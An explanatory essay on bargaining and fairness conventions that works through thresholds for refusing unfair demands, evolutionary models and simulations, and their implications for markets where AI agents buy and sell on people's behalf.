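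The formal version in Scott Garrabrant's *Cooperative Oracles* needs an outcome in which no player feels exploited. He showed that at least one such outcome exists under certain conditions. The main condition is that, whatever the others do, each player can respond in some way without feeling exploited. A continuity condition also rules out some abrupt changes in these responses.

In one of his examples, a prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1. Each player thinks they deserve 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8, and lowers the other's payoff by a further 0.1 for every point their own payoff falls short of 1.1. Both players end up cooperating about 77% of the time and getting about 0.77 each, compared with 0.8 without the penalty. In a simple division of money, a penalty of that size would deter over-demanding as long as fewer than about 9% of agents were exploitable.

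### When a refusal doesn't end the negotiation

The acceptance limits above assume that an over-demander gets nothing after a refusal. If they can still get something worth *f*, ordinary agents have to refuse more often:

*p*(*d*) < ((1/2 − *f*)/(*d* − *f*) − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

If the buyer can follow a failed $110 offer with $150 and lose 10% of the deal's value, *f* is 0.45. Sellers can then accept $110 at most 11% of the time, even if none of them is exploitable. If buyers can't make a second offer, the limit is 56%.

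Sellers could refuse to hear a second offer, but sometimes a buyer has an honest reason to make one, such as learning that the brakes are fine after all. Buyers who can take the same low offer to another seller create a similar problem.

A softer failure isn't always bad, especially when failure is very harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study this idea for computer programs that can read each other's code.

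In one example, two AI assistants are trying to schedule a meeting. Each prefers a different slot, but a third is acceptable to both. If each assistant thinks the other will probably give way, both insist on their favourite slot and the meeting doesn't happen. So merely believing that others are exploitable can cause a failure. The assistants could avoid this by agreeing to use the third slot whenever their demands clash.

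DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least up to a certain point. At that point, each side gets the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. One important assumption is that players won't punish others for being willing to renegotiate, but they don't need to agree on what is fair.

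*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates the result with two countries dividing territory worth 100. If they fail to agree, they fight a war that costs each 50. Renegotiation guarantees that neither ends up with less than zero. The guarantee is useless in the bicycle market, because the seller's worst efficient outcome is a sale at $100, which is no better than keeping the bicycle.

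Making failure less harmful could encourage higher demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, raises this concern in its 2026 research agenda. It expects agents to accept arrangements that limit this harm only if taking part doesn't give the other side a reason to demand more.

Suppose one country demands 90% of the territory, no agents are exploitable, and failed talks lead to war. By the formula above, the other country can accept up to 71% of the time without making the demand profitable. If both sides instead walk away with nothing when talks fail, it can accept at most 56% of the time. Talks then fail 44% of the time rather than 29%, but each failure does much less damage. The average total loss falls from 57 to 44, so walking away is still better than war, provided that the country facing the demand adjusts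 how often it refuses.

### Choosing the fair point

All these rules need a fair starting point. The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, a solution from 2022, provides one that is harder to change by making threats. In the two-player version, a randomly chosen player goes first and takes as much of the gain as possible while still giving the other a reason to go along. Each player's ROSE value is their average payoff over the two possible orders.

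For a simple pie that both sides value in money, the ROSE value gives each side half. The Nash solution gives less to the side that would be hurt more by a failure to agree. Suppose two business partners are dividing $100, and one of them will owe a $20 legal fee if they can't agree. The Nash solution gives that partner $40, while the ROSE value still gives them $50.

This is because the ROSE solution measures gains from a different starting point, which DiGiovanni and colleagues note is the lowest payoff each side could get in an efficient outcome. Here that payoff is zero for both partners. The legal fee doesn't change it, so a partner can't get a larger share by making a breakdown more expensive for the other.

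This could help an AI agent that would otherwise lower its idea of a fair share whenever someone threatened it. But the ROSE value doesn't resist every threat, and some games have more than one ROSE solution. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* also points out that the ROSE value doesn't specify how players would coordinate on using it. Agents that adopt it will still meet others with different ideas of fairness, so they need a rule for when to refuse.

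### Do people refuse often enough?

Going by Camerer's summary of ultimatum experiments, people resist large over-demands better than small ones. To make a demand of 0.6 unprofitable, they would have to refuse an offer of 0.4 at least one time in six. They rarely refuse such offers, so a proposer who demands 0.6 can expect to earn nearly that much, which makes the demand profitable even without exploitable agents.

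If people accept a demand of 0.9 half the time, it earns 0.45 on average, less than an equal split. It would become more profitable than asking for half once exploitable agents exceeded 11% of the population. But someone who cares only about money would already be asking for 0.6, and a demand of 0.9 doesn't beat that until about a third of the population is exploitable. If people accept a demand of 0.9 only 30% of the time, that threshold rises to about 52%.

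Bin Tareaf's human averages are close to the break-even point. If every proposer offers 40% and responders refuse 16% of the time, a demand of 0.6 earns 0.504, slightly more than asking for half. If the averages instead come from an even mix of 30% and 50% offers, and all the refusals are of 30% offers, a demand of 0.7 earns 0.476, and about 11% of agents must be exploitable before it earns more than asking for half.

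## When exploitable agents can be sought out or recognised

Most of the thresholds so far assume that over-demanders don't choose their partners or know anything about them. But real buyers can move on to another seller after a refusal, read reviews, or notice that a seller's messages sound like a chatbot's. Any of these can make over-demanding profitable even when exploitable agents are rare, although some also reduce what a seller loses by refusing.

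### Trying the next seller

Suppose a buyer offers $110 for a bicycle and, if the seller refuses, makes the same offer to someone else. Searching takes time, so after each refusal the buyer keeps only a fraction *s* of the value of an eventual deal. All ordinary sellers refuse. The buyer's average earnings, *V*, then satisfy

*V* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*sV*.

With probability *e*, the seller is exploitable and the buyer gets *d*. Otherwise the buyer starts again, with prospects worth *s* times as much. Solving for *V* shows that this beats asking for half once

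*e* > (1 − *s*)/(2*d* − *s*).

| Value kept after each refusal, *s* | Threshold for *d* = 0.55 | Threshold for *d* = 0.7 | Threshold for *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no second try) | 91% | 71% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 56% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 33% | 11% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

If each refusal costs the buyer 5%, demanding 0.9 pays once about 6% of sellers are exploitable, even though everyone else refuses outright. At that threshold, it takes 17 offers on average to find one. Few people would send 17 offers for a used bicycle, but an AI buying agent could do it in seconds. (Agents don't always use this ability. In Microsoft's simulated market, customers' agents mostly took the first proposal that arrived.)

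Yudkowsky used the paperclip example in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* to warn about this kind of search. The thresholds in the table are also the highest overall acceptance rates sellers can allow. For a buyer who loses 5% per refusal, sellers as a group must accept an offer of $110 less than 6% of the time. If 3% of sellers are exploitable and always accept, the others can accept only about 3% of the time.

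Easy search also leaves less room for honest disagreement. A seller offered $145 could safely accept about 91% of the time if the buyer had no other options, but only 33% of the time if the buyer could move on at a cost of 5%.

### What limits the search

Buyers who search for exploitable sellers can deplete the supply. Suppose 10% of new listings come from exploitable sellers, each with one bicycle, and a new listing replaces each one that sells. Exploitable sellers deal with the first buyer who contacts them, while fair refusers turn over-demanders away and stay on the site longer. Once 44% of all offers are for $110, the exploitable share of current listings has fallen from 10% to about 6%, and searching is no longer worthwhile. Because over-demanders each contact about 17 sellers, they make up only about 4% of buyers, and the other buyers still trade at $150.

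This limit doesn't apply to an agent that can make the same concession any number of times. For example, an AI agent that sells software subscriptions or approves refunds never runs out of stock, so each new over-demander can find it as easily as the previous one did.

Sellers can also wait for another buyer. If each refusal costs a seller 5% too, a fair refuser in this market makes about $48 on average, even though 44% of the offers they get are unfair, while an exploitable seller makes about $33. When each agent had only one meeting, exploitable agents earned more than fair refusers, because refusers got nothing when they turned down an offer. Fair refusers earn more when sellers can easily find another buyer, so people who choose an AI agent by its results would have a reason to choose one that refuses unfair offers.

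### Acting on a hint

A buyer might look for signs that a seller will give way, such as phrasing typical of a certain language model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sellers are exploitable, and a screening tool flags 80 of them along with 45 (5%) of the 900 ordinary sellers. Of the 125 flagged sellers, 64% are exploitable. This is above the 56% needed to make a demand of 0.9 worthwhile, so a buyer who offers $110 to flagged sellers and $150 to everyone else does better than one who always offers $150.

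The table shows what changes if 1,000 buyers do this, each meeting one of the sellers.

| Group | Number | Average change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 1,000 | +$0.95 | +$950 |
| Exploitable sellers with a flag | 80 | −$40 | −$3,200 |
| Ordinary sellers with a flag | 45 | −$50 | −$2,250 |
| Sellers without a flag | 875 | $0 | $0 |

Flagged ordinary sellers lose the most per person because they refuse the $110 offer and make no sale. Their 45 lost sales also eliminate $4,500 of gain, nearly five times what the buyers gain from the tool.

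Wrongly flagged sellers lose more if every buyer uses the same tool. If separate tools made separate mistakes, an ordinary seller would get an unfair offer from about one buyer in 20 and could sell to one of the others. With a shared tool, the same 45 sellers get unfair offers from every buyer. Waiting doesn't help them, and accepting $110 is better than never selling. If some of them start accepting, the flag becomes more accurate and buyers have more reason to rely on it.

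A hint that an agent is exploitable must be much more accurate when such agents are rare. Over-demanding is worthwhile only if the hint is more than (1 − *e*)/(*e*(2*d* − 1)) times as common among exploitable agents as among others, where *e* is the fraction of agents who are exploitable and *d* is the share demanded. For a demand of 0.9, the hint must be about 11 times as common if 10% of agents are exploitable, but 124 times if 1% are. A tool that catches 80% of exploitable agents could therefore wrongly flag up to 7% of other agents in the first case, but only 0.6% in the second.

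The tool in the example wouldn't make smaller over-demands worthwhile either, because offering $130 to flagged sellers earns $44.80 on average, less than a fair deal. But a buyer who can see the flags and also move on at a cost of 5% would make about $88 by contacting only flagged sellers and offering them $110.

### Records of past deals

A record of the prices a seller has accepted is better evidence of whether they can be exploited than the style of their messages. Such records can help over-demanders, but *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) found that they can also make fairness evolve.

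In the simplest version of the model, players take both roles in an ultimatum game and can make a high or a low offer. Some players make low offers and accept any offer. Fair players make high offers and reject low ones, while exploitable players make high offers but would accept low ones. When proposers have no information about responders, the low offerers eventually take over.

Nowak and colleagues then let players who normally make a high offer give slightly less, on average, to responders who might accept less. Exploitable players now earn less than fair ones, so the population can end up either all fair or all low offerers, depending on how it starts. Their formula implies, for example, that if the high offer is 0.4 and responders known to accept less get 0.1 less on average, fair players will displace low offerers when they start as more than 30% of the population.

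In one simulation of the ultimatum game, 100 players could offer any amount and set any minimum they would accept. Each played about 50 games in each role per generation, and a certain fraction of the population learned of each accepted offer. Proposers offered the smaller of their usual amount and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted. Occasionally, they tried a lower offer. When nobody learned about past deals, offers fell close to zero. When enough players did, offers rose close to half.

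Fairness in this model depends on people's readiness to take advantage of anyone with a record of giving way. Giving way therefore loses people money, so it becomes rare. An AI agent with fixed instructions to give way keeps doing so despite the losses, and every buyer can use its record to find it. If 10% of sellers were exploitable and the records were perfect, these sellers would make $10 per sale instead of $50, buyers would gain an average of $54 per purchase, and ordinary sellers would still get $150 for each bicycle.

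The owners of these agents might respond by giving them better instructions. Before the records existed, an exploitable agent in a fair market made $50 per sale like everyone else, so its owner had no reason to change it. Now the agent costs its owner $40 each time. But owners would have to notice the loss, and the employees in Project Deal didn't seem to.

Records can also reward people for being too tough. If proposers know exactly how little a responder will accept, the responder in effect sets the offer. Nowak and colleagues report that proposers then evolve to offer almost everything, unless the model stops people from demanding more as responders than they keep for themselves as proposers. They add this restriction and suggest that the unrestricted case may be unrealistic. But a seller with a record of never going below $190 could benefit from that record, since a buyer with no alternative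 would do better to pay.

### Dealing with the same partner again

People who bargain repeatedly with the same partner build up a private record of each other's behaviour. Repeated bargaining can support fairness, because someone who refuses a bad offer today may get a better one tomorrow. It can also give a persistent over-demander time to wear the other side down.

Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) model both possibilities in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*. In each round, one player offers either half the pie or a small amount, while the other decides at the same time whether to insist on half or accept the small amount. After each round, another follows with probability δ, the discount factor. Some players always do the same thing. Others, called compliers, begin fairly and then go along with their partner's last move. For example, a complying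 accepter who has just received a low offer will accept a low offer in the next round.

Compliers on both sides can hold off players who always make and accept low offers, but only if the game is short. The critical discount factor is

δ = (1 − *h*)/(1 − *l*),

where *h* is the high offer and *l* the low one. With offers of 0.5 and 0.05, it is about 0.53, which means an average of just over two rounds.

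The formula comes from the payoff to an agent who keeps offering 0.05 to a complying accepter. The accepter refuses in the first round and accepts in every later one, so the offerer gets nothing once and 0.95 from then on, an average of 0.95δ over the expected length of the game. This is 0.285 when δ is 0.3, less than the 0.5 from fair offers, but 0.855 when δ is 0.9. A low offer of *l* amounts to a demand of *d* = 1 − *l*, so the critical value of δ is 1/(2*d*). This is the same as the threshold for exploitable agents under random matching, because in both cases the over-demander needs to succeed that fraction of the time to average 0.5.

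Above the critical value, the only fair pairing that resists players who always make and accept low offers is complying offerers with accepters who always insist on half. These accepters never reward a low offer, and complying offerers treat them better than they treat anyone who settles for less. In long games, however, low offerers combined with complying accepters can displace even this pairing.

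Mandal and colleagues also simulated evolution with rare random changes of strategy, starting from populations of entirely unfair players. When payoffs strongly influenced which strategies spread, longer games led to less fairness. In large populations, fairness dropped abruptly at the critical value. With 50 players on each side, pairs of compliers were common when δ was 0.3 but almost absent when it was 0.9.

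The players in this model remember only one round, and an AI agent could plausibly have the same fault. An agent that orders supplies every week might refuse a bad price once, then treat it as the normal price because it was the last one quoted. The model can't show how a person who remembers a whole history of low offers would respond.

### Unequal terms between marked groups

Buyers who know nothing about a particular seller may still have expectations about sellers of that kind. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) showed that such expectations can produce lasting inequality between groups that differ only in a visible mark, or tag.

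The agents play the demand game, asking for 30%, 50% or 70% of the pie. Half of the 100 agents have a dark tag and half a light one. Each agent remembers its last 20 encounters with each tag group. It chooses its demand at random 20% of the time and otherwise makes the demand that would have done best in those encounters. All the agents follow the same rules, and none is exploitable at the start.

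In one run, agents in both groups settled on equal splits within their own group within 225 periods. But when a dark agent met a light one, the dark agent usually asked for 70% and the light one for 30%. In another run, the dark agents again split equally with each other, but the light agents often failed to agree among themselves and also got less than the dark agents they met.

Once such a pattern exists, neither side gains by leaving it. The earlier thresholds for a demand of 0.7 also apply here, with 40% for a light agent deciding whether to yield and about 71% for a dark agent deciding whether to over-demand.

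But the 71% threshold now applies only to agents with a certain tag. If 8% of all sellers accept $130, a buyer who can't tell sellers apart should offer $150. But if nearly all of those sellers use AI agents and buyers can tell who does, it may be best to offer AI agents $130 and everyone else $150. A tag can therefore pick out a group in which most agents are exploitable, even if exploitable agents are a small minority of the market.

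Axtell and colleagues prove that equal splits within and between groups are still stochastically stable if memories are long and the population is much larger than the memory length. But a population can take extremely long to reach them. Even with ten agents of each type, moves from a class system to equality were too rare for them to measure how long the class system lasted.

A few unusual members can influence how others treat a whole group. *Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor, 2021) used a similar model but let some agents get more than others when bargaining failed. These agents have less to lose, so they can risk asking for more. Even one of them made everyone in its group more likely to end up with favourable terms, because agents who dealt with it applied what they learned to the rest of the group. The same mechanism should work in reverse, so that a few sellers' agents that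 give way worsen the offers other AI agents get, but the paper didn't model that case.

### Does the smaller group do worse?

AI agents may at first be a minority in many markets, which could put them at a disadvantage even if they bargain as well as people. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, modelled two groups whose members divide ten units by asking for four, five or six. When the groups were the same size, nearly 60% of simulations ended in equal splits between them, and each group came out ahead in half of the rest. When one group made up 1% of the population, it got the smaller share in about 62% of simulations and the larger share in less than 7%.

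Members of a small group meet outsiders far more often than members of a large group do, so the minority adapts faster. Asking for four is safe when nobody knows what to expect, so the minority often learns to do that, and the majority slowly learns to ask for six. Bruner calls this the cultural Red King effect, after a similar effect in biology in which the species that evolves more slowly gets the better deal. O'Connor (2017) found in *The Cultural Red King Effect* that risk aversion makes it stronger.

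The effect depends on how people learn. It disappeared when Bruner had the same proportion of each group switch to its best reply in each round, because both groups then adapted at the same speed. It also depends on the game. In *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, Amadae and Watts (2023) found that majorities gain the advantage in Hawk–Dove games when conflict greatly reduces payoffs, but minorities gain it when conflict reduces them only slightly.

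Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the effect on 112 people in 14 sessions. In each session, a minority of two people bargained for 100 rounds with members of a majority of six, and nobody knew that there were groups. Players could ask for $4 or $6 out of $10. In the first 20 rounds, both groups asked for $4 about equally often. In the last 20, the minority did so 69% of the time and the majority 50% (p = 0.04).

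Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive, because a test with so few sessions had only a 58% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They also left out the option of asking for $5, so that participants' sense of fairness wouldn't decide the outcome. The experiment therefore can't show whether being in a minority would weaken an equal split that people already practise. Bruner's simulations don't show this either, since they start from random mixtures of strategies.

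An AI agent with fixed instructions doesn't learn from its interactions. Under the Red King effect, in which the side that learns more slowly can gain an advantage, this should help an agent that always insists on half, because people who deal with it often will have to adapt. It doesn't help an agent instructed to close every sale, because that agent will accept a bad offer rather than lose the deal.

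### Would labelling AI agents contain the problem?

Suppose a website has to show which sellers are AI agents. These agents make up 20% of sellers, and 70% of them are exploitable, so 14% of all sellers are exploitable. The table shows the better choice for a buyer deciding between offering $110 and $150, assuming that all non-exploitable sellers refuse $110.

| What the buyer can do | AI status hidden | AI status shown |
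|---|---|---|
| Make one offer | $150 to everyone | $110 to AI agents, $150 to people |
| Move on after a refusal, at a cost of 5% | $110 to everyone | $110 to AI agents only |

If buyers can make only one offer, the label causes unfair demands that wouldn't otherwise be worthwhile. Human sellers avoid these demands, but the 30% of AI agents that refuse $110 lose sales because the other agents accept it. If buyers can easily search for another seller, unfair demands are worthwhile even without a label, and the label spares human sellers most of them. So whether labelling helps depends largely on how easily buyers can switch sellers.

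Even if buyers can tell AI agents from people, human sellers aren't fully protected. While AI agents still have bicycles to sell at $110, fewer buyers will pay a person $150. If these agents could supply the whole market, human sellers would have to lower their prices to sell anything, whatever they or their customers thought was fair. Buyers might also start treating people the way they are used to treating AI agents.

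Labels also affect how owners instruct their agents. If nearly every buyer offers $110 to any seller labelled as an AI, an agent that insists on $150 rarely makes a sale, so its owner has reason to let it accept $110. The unfair price could then become the convention for all AI agents, including the 30% that used to refuse it.

Such a convention is hard to maintain if sellers can drop the label. *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, by Popa-Wyatt, Mühlenbernd and Wyatt, studies how visible signals affect unfairness between groups, including when agents choose their own signals. According to O'Connor, models of this kind show that unfair conventions can't last if members of the worse-off group can switch tags, and are less likely to arise if tags are ambiguous. If disclosure were voluntary, owners whose agents got worse offers would stop disclosing.

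A moderately unreliable label might also prevent a separate convention from forming. In Bruner's model, with a minority of 25%, the Red King effect disappeared once people misread more than about 5% of group labels. But these mistakes hurt the people who are misread. For example, someone who uses an AI tool to polish their messages might be mistaken for an exploitable agent and get $110 offers.

A label could instead show that an agent has passed a test of whether it refuses unfair offers. Buyers would then have a reason to offer $150 to labelled agents, whether or not they were AI, and owners of exploitable agents would have a reason to fix them. The test would need to be hard to cheat. If buyers can make only one offer, the label protects its holders from $110 offers as long as no more than 56% of them are in fact exploitable. If buyers can move on to another agent at a cost of 5%, the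 label stops protecting its holders once about 6% of them are exploitable.

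## How willingness to yield spreads while the convention still looks fair

So far, the share of exploitable agents, *e*, has been a known number. In a fair market, where every buyer offers $150, yielding agents and fair refusers earn the same. This makes *e* hard to observe, and it can rise without changing any price.

### Drift and turnover

If owners copy each other's agents at random, the share *e* of yielding agents is as likely to rise as to fall. When 10 of 100 sellers have yielding agents, one round of copying typically moves *e* by about 3 percentage points. In a market of 10,000 sellers with the same starting share, it typically moves *e* by about 0.3 points.

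A buyer who can make only one offer gains by demanding 0.9 once *e* is above 56%. If *e* starts at 10% and changes only through random copying, it has about an 18% chance (10/56) of reaching that level before yielding agents die out. The time this takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of sellers, so in a large market it would take a long time by chance alone.

AI agents can change much faster than this, because many sellers may use the same product. If 30% of sellers rely on one company's agent, an update that puts more weight on closing sales could raise *e* by up to 30 percentage points overnight.

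Ordinary turnover can also raise *e*. Suppose every agent refuses unfair offers at first, but each month 5% of owners replace their agent for reasons unrelated to its earnings, such as price or ease of use. If 60% of the new agents yield, *e* reaches 30% after about 14 months and 56% after a little over four years. If buyers can move on to another seller at a cost of 5%, the threshold is only 6%, and the market reaches it in about two months. The usual price can still be $150 then, because buyers don't yet know that a lower offer would be profitable.

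### Who pays for refusing

When a share *x* of buyers demand *d*, an agent that yields earns *x*(1 − *d*) more per meeting than a fair agent that refuses. The table shows this difference for *x* = 2%.

| Offer | Seller's gain from accepting | Average advantage of yielding |
|---|---|---|
| $145 | $45 | $0.90 |
| $130 | $30 | $0.60 |
| $110 | $10 | $0.20 |
| $100 | $0 | $0 |

Yielding has the greatest advantage when over-demands are small, because the seller gives up more by refusing them. If owners copy agents in proportion to the agents' earnings, and 2% of buyers offer $145, the share of agents that yield would rise from 10% to 50% in about 120 rounds of copying. If those buyers offered $110, it would take about 540 rounds.

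The buyers who offer $145 may think it is a fair price, so yielding can spread even if nobody is greedy. An agent that learns to accept $145 won't necessarily accept $110, but an owner who notices only that refusals lose sales may switch to an agent that accepts anything above its limit.

A seller who refuses a $110 offer loses $10 and gives buyers less reason to make such offers, but nearly all of that benefit goes to other sellers. In a market of 1,000 sellers, one seller who starts yielding raises the overall acceptance rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so each seller would rather let others refuse.

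### A simulated collapse

Dawid and Dermietzel simulated a population of 100 agents in which this weakness could develop. In each period, every agent bargained with one randomly chosen partner. There were twelve possible strategies. Eleven were fixed demands, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The twelfth was the responsive strategy from Ellingsen's model, which takes whatever a fixed demand leaves.

In a slightly modified version of the demand game, two players whose demands fit within the pie divide all of it in proportion to what they asked for. Someone who asks for 0.5 while their partner asks for 0.2 therefore gets 0.71.

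Each run started from a random mixture of strategies and lasted 50,000 periods. Agents occasionally copied someone else's strategy, favouring strategies that had earned more, but with a 1% chance they picked one at random instead.

Without the responsive strategy, nearly everyone soon asked for half and kept doing so, regardless of how often agents updated their strategies or how many others they could observe. With the responsive strategy, the population switched between long periods of equal splits and periods in which most negotiations failed.

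In one of these runs, which Dawid and Dermietzel follow closely, all agents updated every 50 periods and copied others with probability proportional to those agents' success. Average demands stayed close to half for more than 20,000 periods, but the number of fair refusers varied widely as responsive agents replaced them and then became less common again.

Shortly before period 20,000, after a stretch when almost everyone was a fair refuser, a substantial share of agents became responsive. Random changes had introduced a few responsive agents and some agents who asked for only 0.2. A responsive agent got 0.8 from a partner who asked for 0.2, while a fair refuser got 0.71. This briefly gave the responsive strategy an advantage, and chance increased its numbers further.

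Equal splits remained the usual outcome until about period 23,000, when random changes produced a few agents who demanded the whole pie. These agents got all of it from responsive partners and nothing from fair refusers. By the 1/(2*d*) threshold, demanding the whole pie earns more than asking for half only if at least about half the population yields. Others copied the new strategy until both the fair refusers and the responsive agents had disappeared. The over-demanders had nobody left to exploit, so nearly every negotiation failed and average earnings fell almost to zero.

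After the collapse, some agents asked for more than half and others for exactly the remainder. Responsive agents spread through these populations and attracted over-demanders, which led to another collapse. A population of fair refusers emerged only after almost 10,000 periods, and the equal split then lasted until the end of the run.

Yielding agents were therefore numerous for about 3,000 periods, or 60 rounds of updating, before the collapse. An observer could have seen the danger during that time by testing agents with unfair demands, because the convention looked secure from the usual deal alone.

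### How learning affects the damage

Dawid and Dermietzel then varied how agents learned. In these runs, an updating agent looked at the earnings of a random group of 5, 30 or 100 agents and copied the best performer. Agents updated every 5 or 50 periods on average, either all at once or at separate times. The table shows how far demands were from 0.5, averaged over all 50,000 periods and 20 runs per setting.

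| When agents update | Best of 5 | Best of 30 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, every 50 periods | 0.219 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| Together, every 5 periods | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| Separately, about every 50 periods | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| Separately, about every 5 periods | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.041 |

A deviation of 0.219 would result if everyone demanded the whole pie 44% of the time and half of it otherwise. Agents in the setting with that deviation earned an average of 0.297, compared with 0.46 in the setting with the smallest deviation. Since every successful negotiation yields an average of 0.5 per player, about 41% of negotiations failed in the first setting and 8% in the second.

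Observing more agents usually helped, because populations recovered faster. But collapses became more frequent when everyone copied the single best performer. Two random changes could be enough to start a collapse, if one produced a responsive agent, the other produced an agent who asked for less than half, and the two met. The responsive agent might then earn the most, and the whole population would copy it at the next update. When agents update every 50 periods, two particular agents have about a 40% chance of meeting between updates.

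Updating more often usually reduced deviations, because agents abandoned bad strategies sooner. But it increased deviations when everyone updated at the same time and copied the best of 100, because the whole population could follow one agent's lucky results. Updating at different times reduced this problem, because agents then based their choices on results from different periods.

These results suggest that publishing every agent's earnings would shorten a collapse but wouldn't necessarily prevent one. The fast recoveries may depend on agents having only a dozen strategies to try. Dawid and Dermietzel acknowledge that strong imitation might work less well with many more possible demands, as in a market where people can name any price.

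Carpenter found more stability in a simulation that stayed closer to the replicator dynamics. It had 1,000 agents and no random changes of strategy, and average payoffs directly determined each strategy's share in the next period. The population settled on equal splits if it started with enough fair refusers.

This design leaves out the process that caused the collapses. If fair refusers and responsive agents both earn half, their shares don't change, and no over-demander can appear later to exploit the responsive agents. The simulation can therefore show whether a population will become fair, but not how long it will stay fair. Carpenter also found that simulations usually selected the same equilibria as the numerical analysis, but often with different shares of each strategy. Two populations can therefore both split everything equally while one has far more yielding agents than the other.

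### Noise among proposers and responders

Fair offers last longer if something keeps replacing the refusers that selection removes. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson studied this in *Learning To Be Imperfect* (1995), using an ultimatum game with a pie of 40 units. Proposers could offer any whole number from 1 to 40, and each responder had a minimum they would accept. Successful strategies spread, but a small fraction of each group misread the situation and acted at random.

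Random behaviour, or noise, has opposite effects among proposers and responders. Proposers who act at random make some low offers. Refusing these offers costs responders money, so responders become more accepting. Some responders who act at random refuse low offers, which makes such offers less profitable. The table shows the usual offer after the population, which started with an even spread of strategies, had settled.

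| Responders' noise relative to proposers' | Usual offer, as a share of the pie |
|---|---|
| Ten times as high | 22.5% |
| The same | 17.5% |
| One tenth | 5–7.5% |
| One hundredth | 2.5% (the minimum) |

The levels in this table can take a long time to appear. When responders were less noisy than proposers, offers often seemed to settle at around 20%, then fell much later.

When the usual offer was 22.5%, almost no responder insisted on more, and many would have accepted much less. Just enough responders refused lower offers to make those offers unprofitable. Someone who saw only the accepted offers could not tell how many responders would have refused a lower one.

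In a version where noise depended on how much was at stake, a population that began with everyone offering half and refusing anything less still ended up with offers of 25%. Part of the reason is that lower offers take fewer refusers to maintain. If the usual offer is 20 of the 40 units, more than one responder in 21 must refuse 19 to make it unprofitable, but if the usual offer is 10, only slightly more than one in 31 must refuse 9.

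Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier than proposers because they usually have less to lose. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, illustrate this with an example of splitting ten euros. A responder who refuses one euro loses only that euro, but a proposer who offers one euro and is refused, when two would have been accepted, loses the eight they could have kept. If people pay less attention when less is at stake, responders will make more mistakes.

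This also helps explain why anyone keeps refusing money. Gale and colleagues compare it to tipping in a restaurant one will never visit again. The losses are too small and infrequent for learning to eliminate the habit.

### How much noisier responders must be

A version with two offers shows how strong this effect has to be. The proposer offers either half the pie, which everyone accepts, or a quarter. A share *x* of proposers offer a quarter, demanding 0.75 for themselves, and a share *e* of responders would accept that offer. Demanding 0.75 is more profitable than offering half when *e* is above two thirds.

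Proposers' noise keeps *x* slightly above zero, so responders who yield earn a little more than those who refuse, and *e* rises. Responders' noise pulls *e* back towards one half, because a responder who chooses at random refuses half the time. When both kinds of noise are very small, these forces balance if

*r* = *e*(1 − *e*) / [(2 − 3*e*)(2*e* − 1)],

where *r* is the responders' noise divided by the proposers'. For *e* between one half and two thirds, the right-hand side is never less than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If *r* is below that, no such balance exists and low offers eventually take over.

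If responders are ten times as noisy as proposers, *e* settles at about 53%. Nearly every proposer still offers half, even though most responders would accept a quarter. A shock that pushed *e* above about 64% would end the fair convention.

This protection depends on what responders do when they aren't paying attention. Gale and colleagues found that offers fell when responders' noise favoured accepting very little. An AI agent's default instructions could have the same effect. Suppose 70% of newly installed seller agents accept $125, a quarter of the gain. Turnover then pushes *e* towards 70%, above the two-thirds threshold, so more turnover makes the convention less secure.

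Akdeniz and van Veelen criticise the model as an explanation of human behaviour. They argue that its results come mainly from a bias in the random changes, since a responder who accepts almost anything can only change by becoming more demanding. When they limited these changes to small steps up or down, offers and minimum demands fell. The model also predicts that the higher a minimum demand is, the rarer it will be, which isn't what experiments find.

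The criticism is convincing for people, whose refusals seem to need another explanation. It is weaker for a market in AI agents, where an owner who switches products may get an agent that behaves completely differently. The direction of the bias then depends on which agents companies sell and what default instructions they give them, so researchers could measure it directly.

### The same weakness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

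Cooperation can break down in the same way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit-for-tat players cooperate with each other but stop cooperating with anyone who defects, so a lone defector gains little.

In a population that uses tit-for-tat, players who always cooperate earn the same as everyone else and can spread by chance. Once there are enough of these cooperators, defectors can take over by exploiting them. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, because defectors couldn't have invaded on their own.

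We can use the payoffs in García and Traulsen's *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) to calculate how many unconditional cooperators it takes for defecting to do better than cooperating. Each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. With an average of ten rounds, a defector earns 4 points per round from an unconditional cooperator and 1.3 from a tit-for-tat player. Defecting therefore does better once unconditional cooperators exceed 63% of the population. This threshold corresponds to the 56% threshold for a demand of 0.9.

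Defectors give players a reason to return to tit-for-tat, which averages 0.9 points per round against a defector, while unconditional cooperation gets nothing. In one-off bargaining, over-demanders instead give players a reason to yield, so a fair convention is less able to correct itself unless players who refuse can easily find another partner or gain a reputation for firmness.

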